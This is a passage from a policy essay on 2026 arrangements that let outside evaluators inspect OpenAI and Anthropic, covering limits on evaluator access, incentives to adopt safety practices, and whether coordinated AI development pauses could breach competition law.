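Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

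OpenAI's other evaluators have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says this work will be less extensive than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

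Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because evaluators who can talk only to approved staff and cannot read the company's internal messages have little of the access an employee has. In a report reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

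Anthropic's arrangements vary too. METR has the widest access, while SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the first evaluator it named, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should evaluate it.

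Inspecting an AI developer is hard even when it cooperates. After the July attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents' judgement was much worse than a human researcher's. An inspector in that position might struggle to reach the 22% chance of detection required for restraint in the example.

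Rivals may also have to wait for an evaluator to publish its findings. If each period in the example is a month, and the evaluator finds a breach in the first month of a four-month pilot but reports it only at the end, the other developers learn of it one month too late to deter it. Frequent short notices limited to whether a developer had kept its promises would support conditional restraint better than a long report at the end.

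### Why did OpenAI follow?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives his own account of how safety practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says customers and the media can have a similar effect.

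This is closer to imitation than anything else in the record, because companies adopt a practice that has visibly helped a competitor. If a practice costs 0.1 and brings in recruits worth 0.12, a company gains by adopting it whatever the risk of disaster. The evidence is one executive's recollection, though, and recruits may not report their reasons accurately. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to help them get the job.

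Competition for a good reputation would explain why OpenAI matched the pledge within hours and then offered less access than the pledge's wording suggested. Recruits and customers can see a pledge at once, but few will compare the terms of access. The practical drawbacks of letting outsiders see trade secrets would also explain the limited access, as would OpenAI's own account that the pilot is a beginning.

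OpenAI was certainly under outside pressure, but California's lawsuit cannot have started the pilot. The lawsuit came in the same week as the pilot, and Reuters had reported negotiations with outside reviewers a month earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the pilot to the lawsuit and says that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. In the statement that ITPro cites as an admission, OpenAI says only that the pilot supports its commitments under the accord.

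If Anthropic had admitted METR only on condition that OpenAI gave evaluators equal access, it should have cut METR's access, or threatened to, after OpenAI made a more limited offer. Instead, two weeks later, Amodei called for a law requiring embedded evaluators and announced the training delay. Two weeks is a short time, and a company might give a rival longer to catch up. But so far the developers have acted as if their promises are separate, with no sign that one will withdraw its promise if another fails.

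### Could a safety pact be a cartel?

An agreement to slow down would limit what five competitors sell and when, which competition law normally forbids. Customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for existing ones. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Beyond the legal risk, having few companies and prompt inspection helps a cartel as much as it helps a safety agreement. Economists use the same kind of inequality to work out when companies can keep prices high, where g is the gain from undercutting the others and v is the profit lost when the cartel collapses. Companies that meet to discuss training schedules could also discuss prices, and an inspector who visits all of them could carry commercial secrets between them.

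A pact might even reduce safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree on a modest safety standard, which would remove the competitive pressure to exceed it.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. European law allows some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers, but not if they eliminate competition in a large part of the market. That condition would be hard to meet for a pact among nearly all the leading developers.

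The reply is that much depends on what the companies agree. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for stopping work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, sets out four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any developer's model fails.
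- The law requires testing and pauses.

A company that pauses voluntarily, or because the law requires it, needs no agreement with a competitor. The legal risk is greatest in the second and third versions, which are also the closest to conditional restraint. An auditor could reduce that risk by telling each company only whether the others had passed, without revealing their plans. Separate promises to admit evaluators avoid most of the risk, because each company can still set its own prices and release dates.

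For agreements on speed, the stronger reply is that a legislature can weigh harms that a court applying competition law may have to ignore. In the earlier example, the public lost 95 in a disaster. If the public loses 1 because a delay makes products later and more expensive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 1.05 percentage points. A legislature that accepted this reasoning could permit a specific agreement, supervise it and set an end date.

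It could also impose the delay itself. Amodei's November proposals include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. A legal waiting period would bind all the developers under a country's jurisdiction, so none would have to trust the others to sign, and a regulator could punish a breach without any developer resuming the race to develop AI.

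Legislation doesn't remove the suspicion that established companies are protecting themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that when rules are made for developers that can afford "armies of lawyers", those developers get to write the rules and shut out newcomers. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would not affect most newcomers until they caught up. It would still slow any that did, so the companies already at the frontier should not set the capability level at which it applies.
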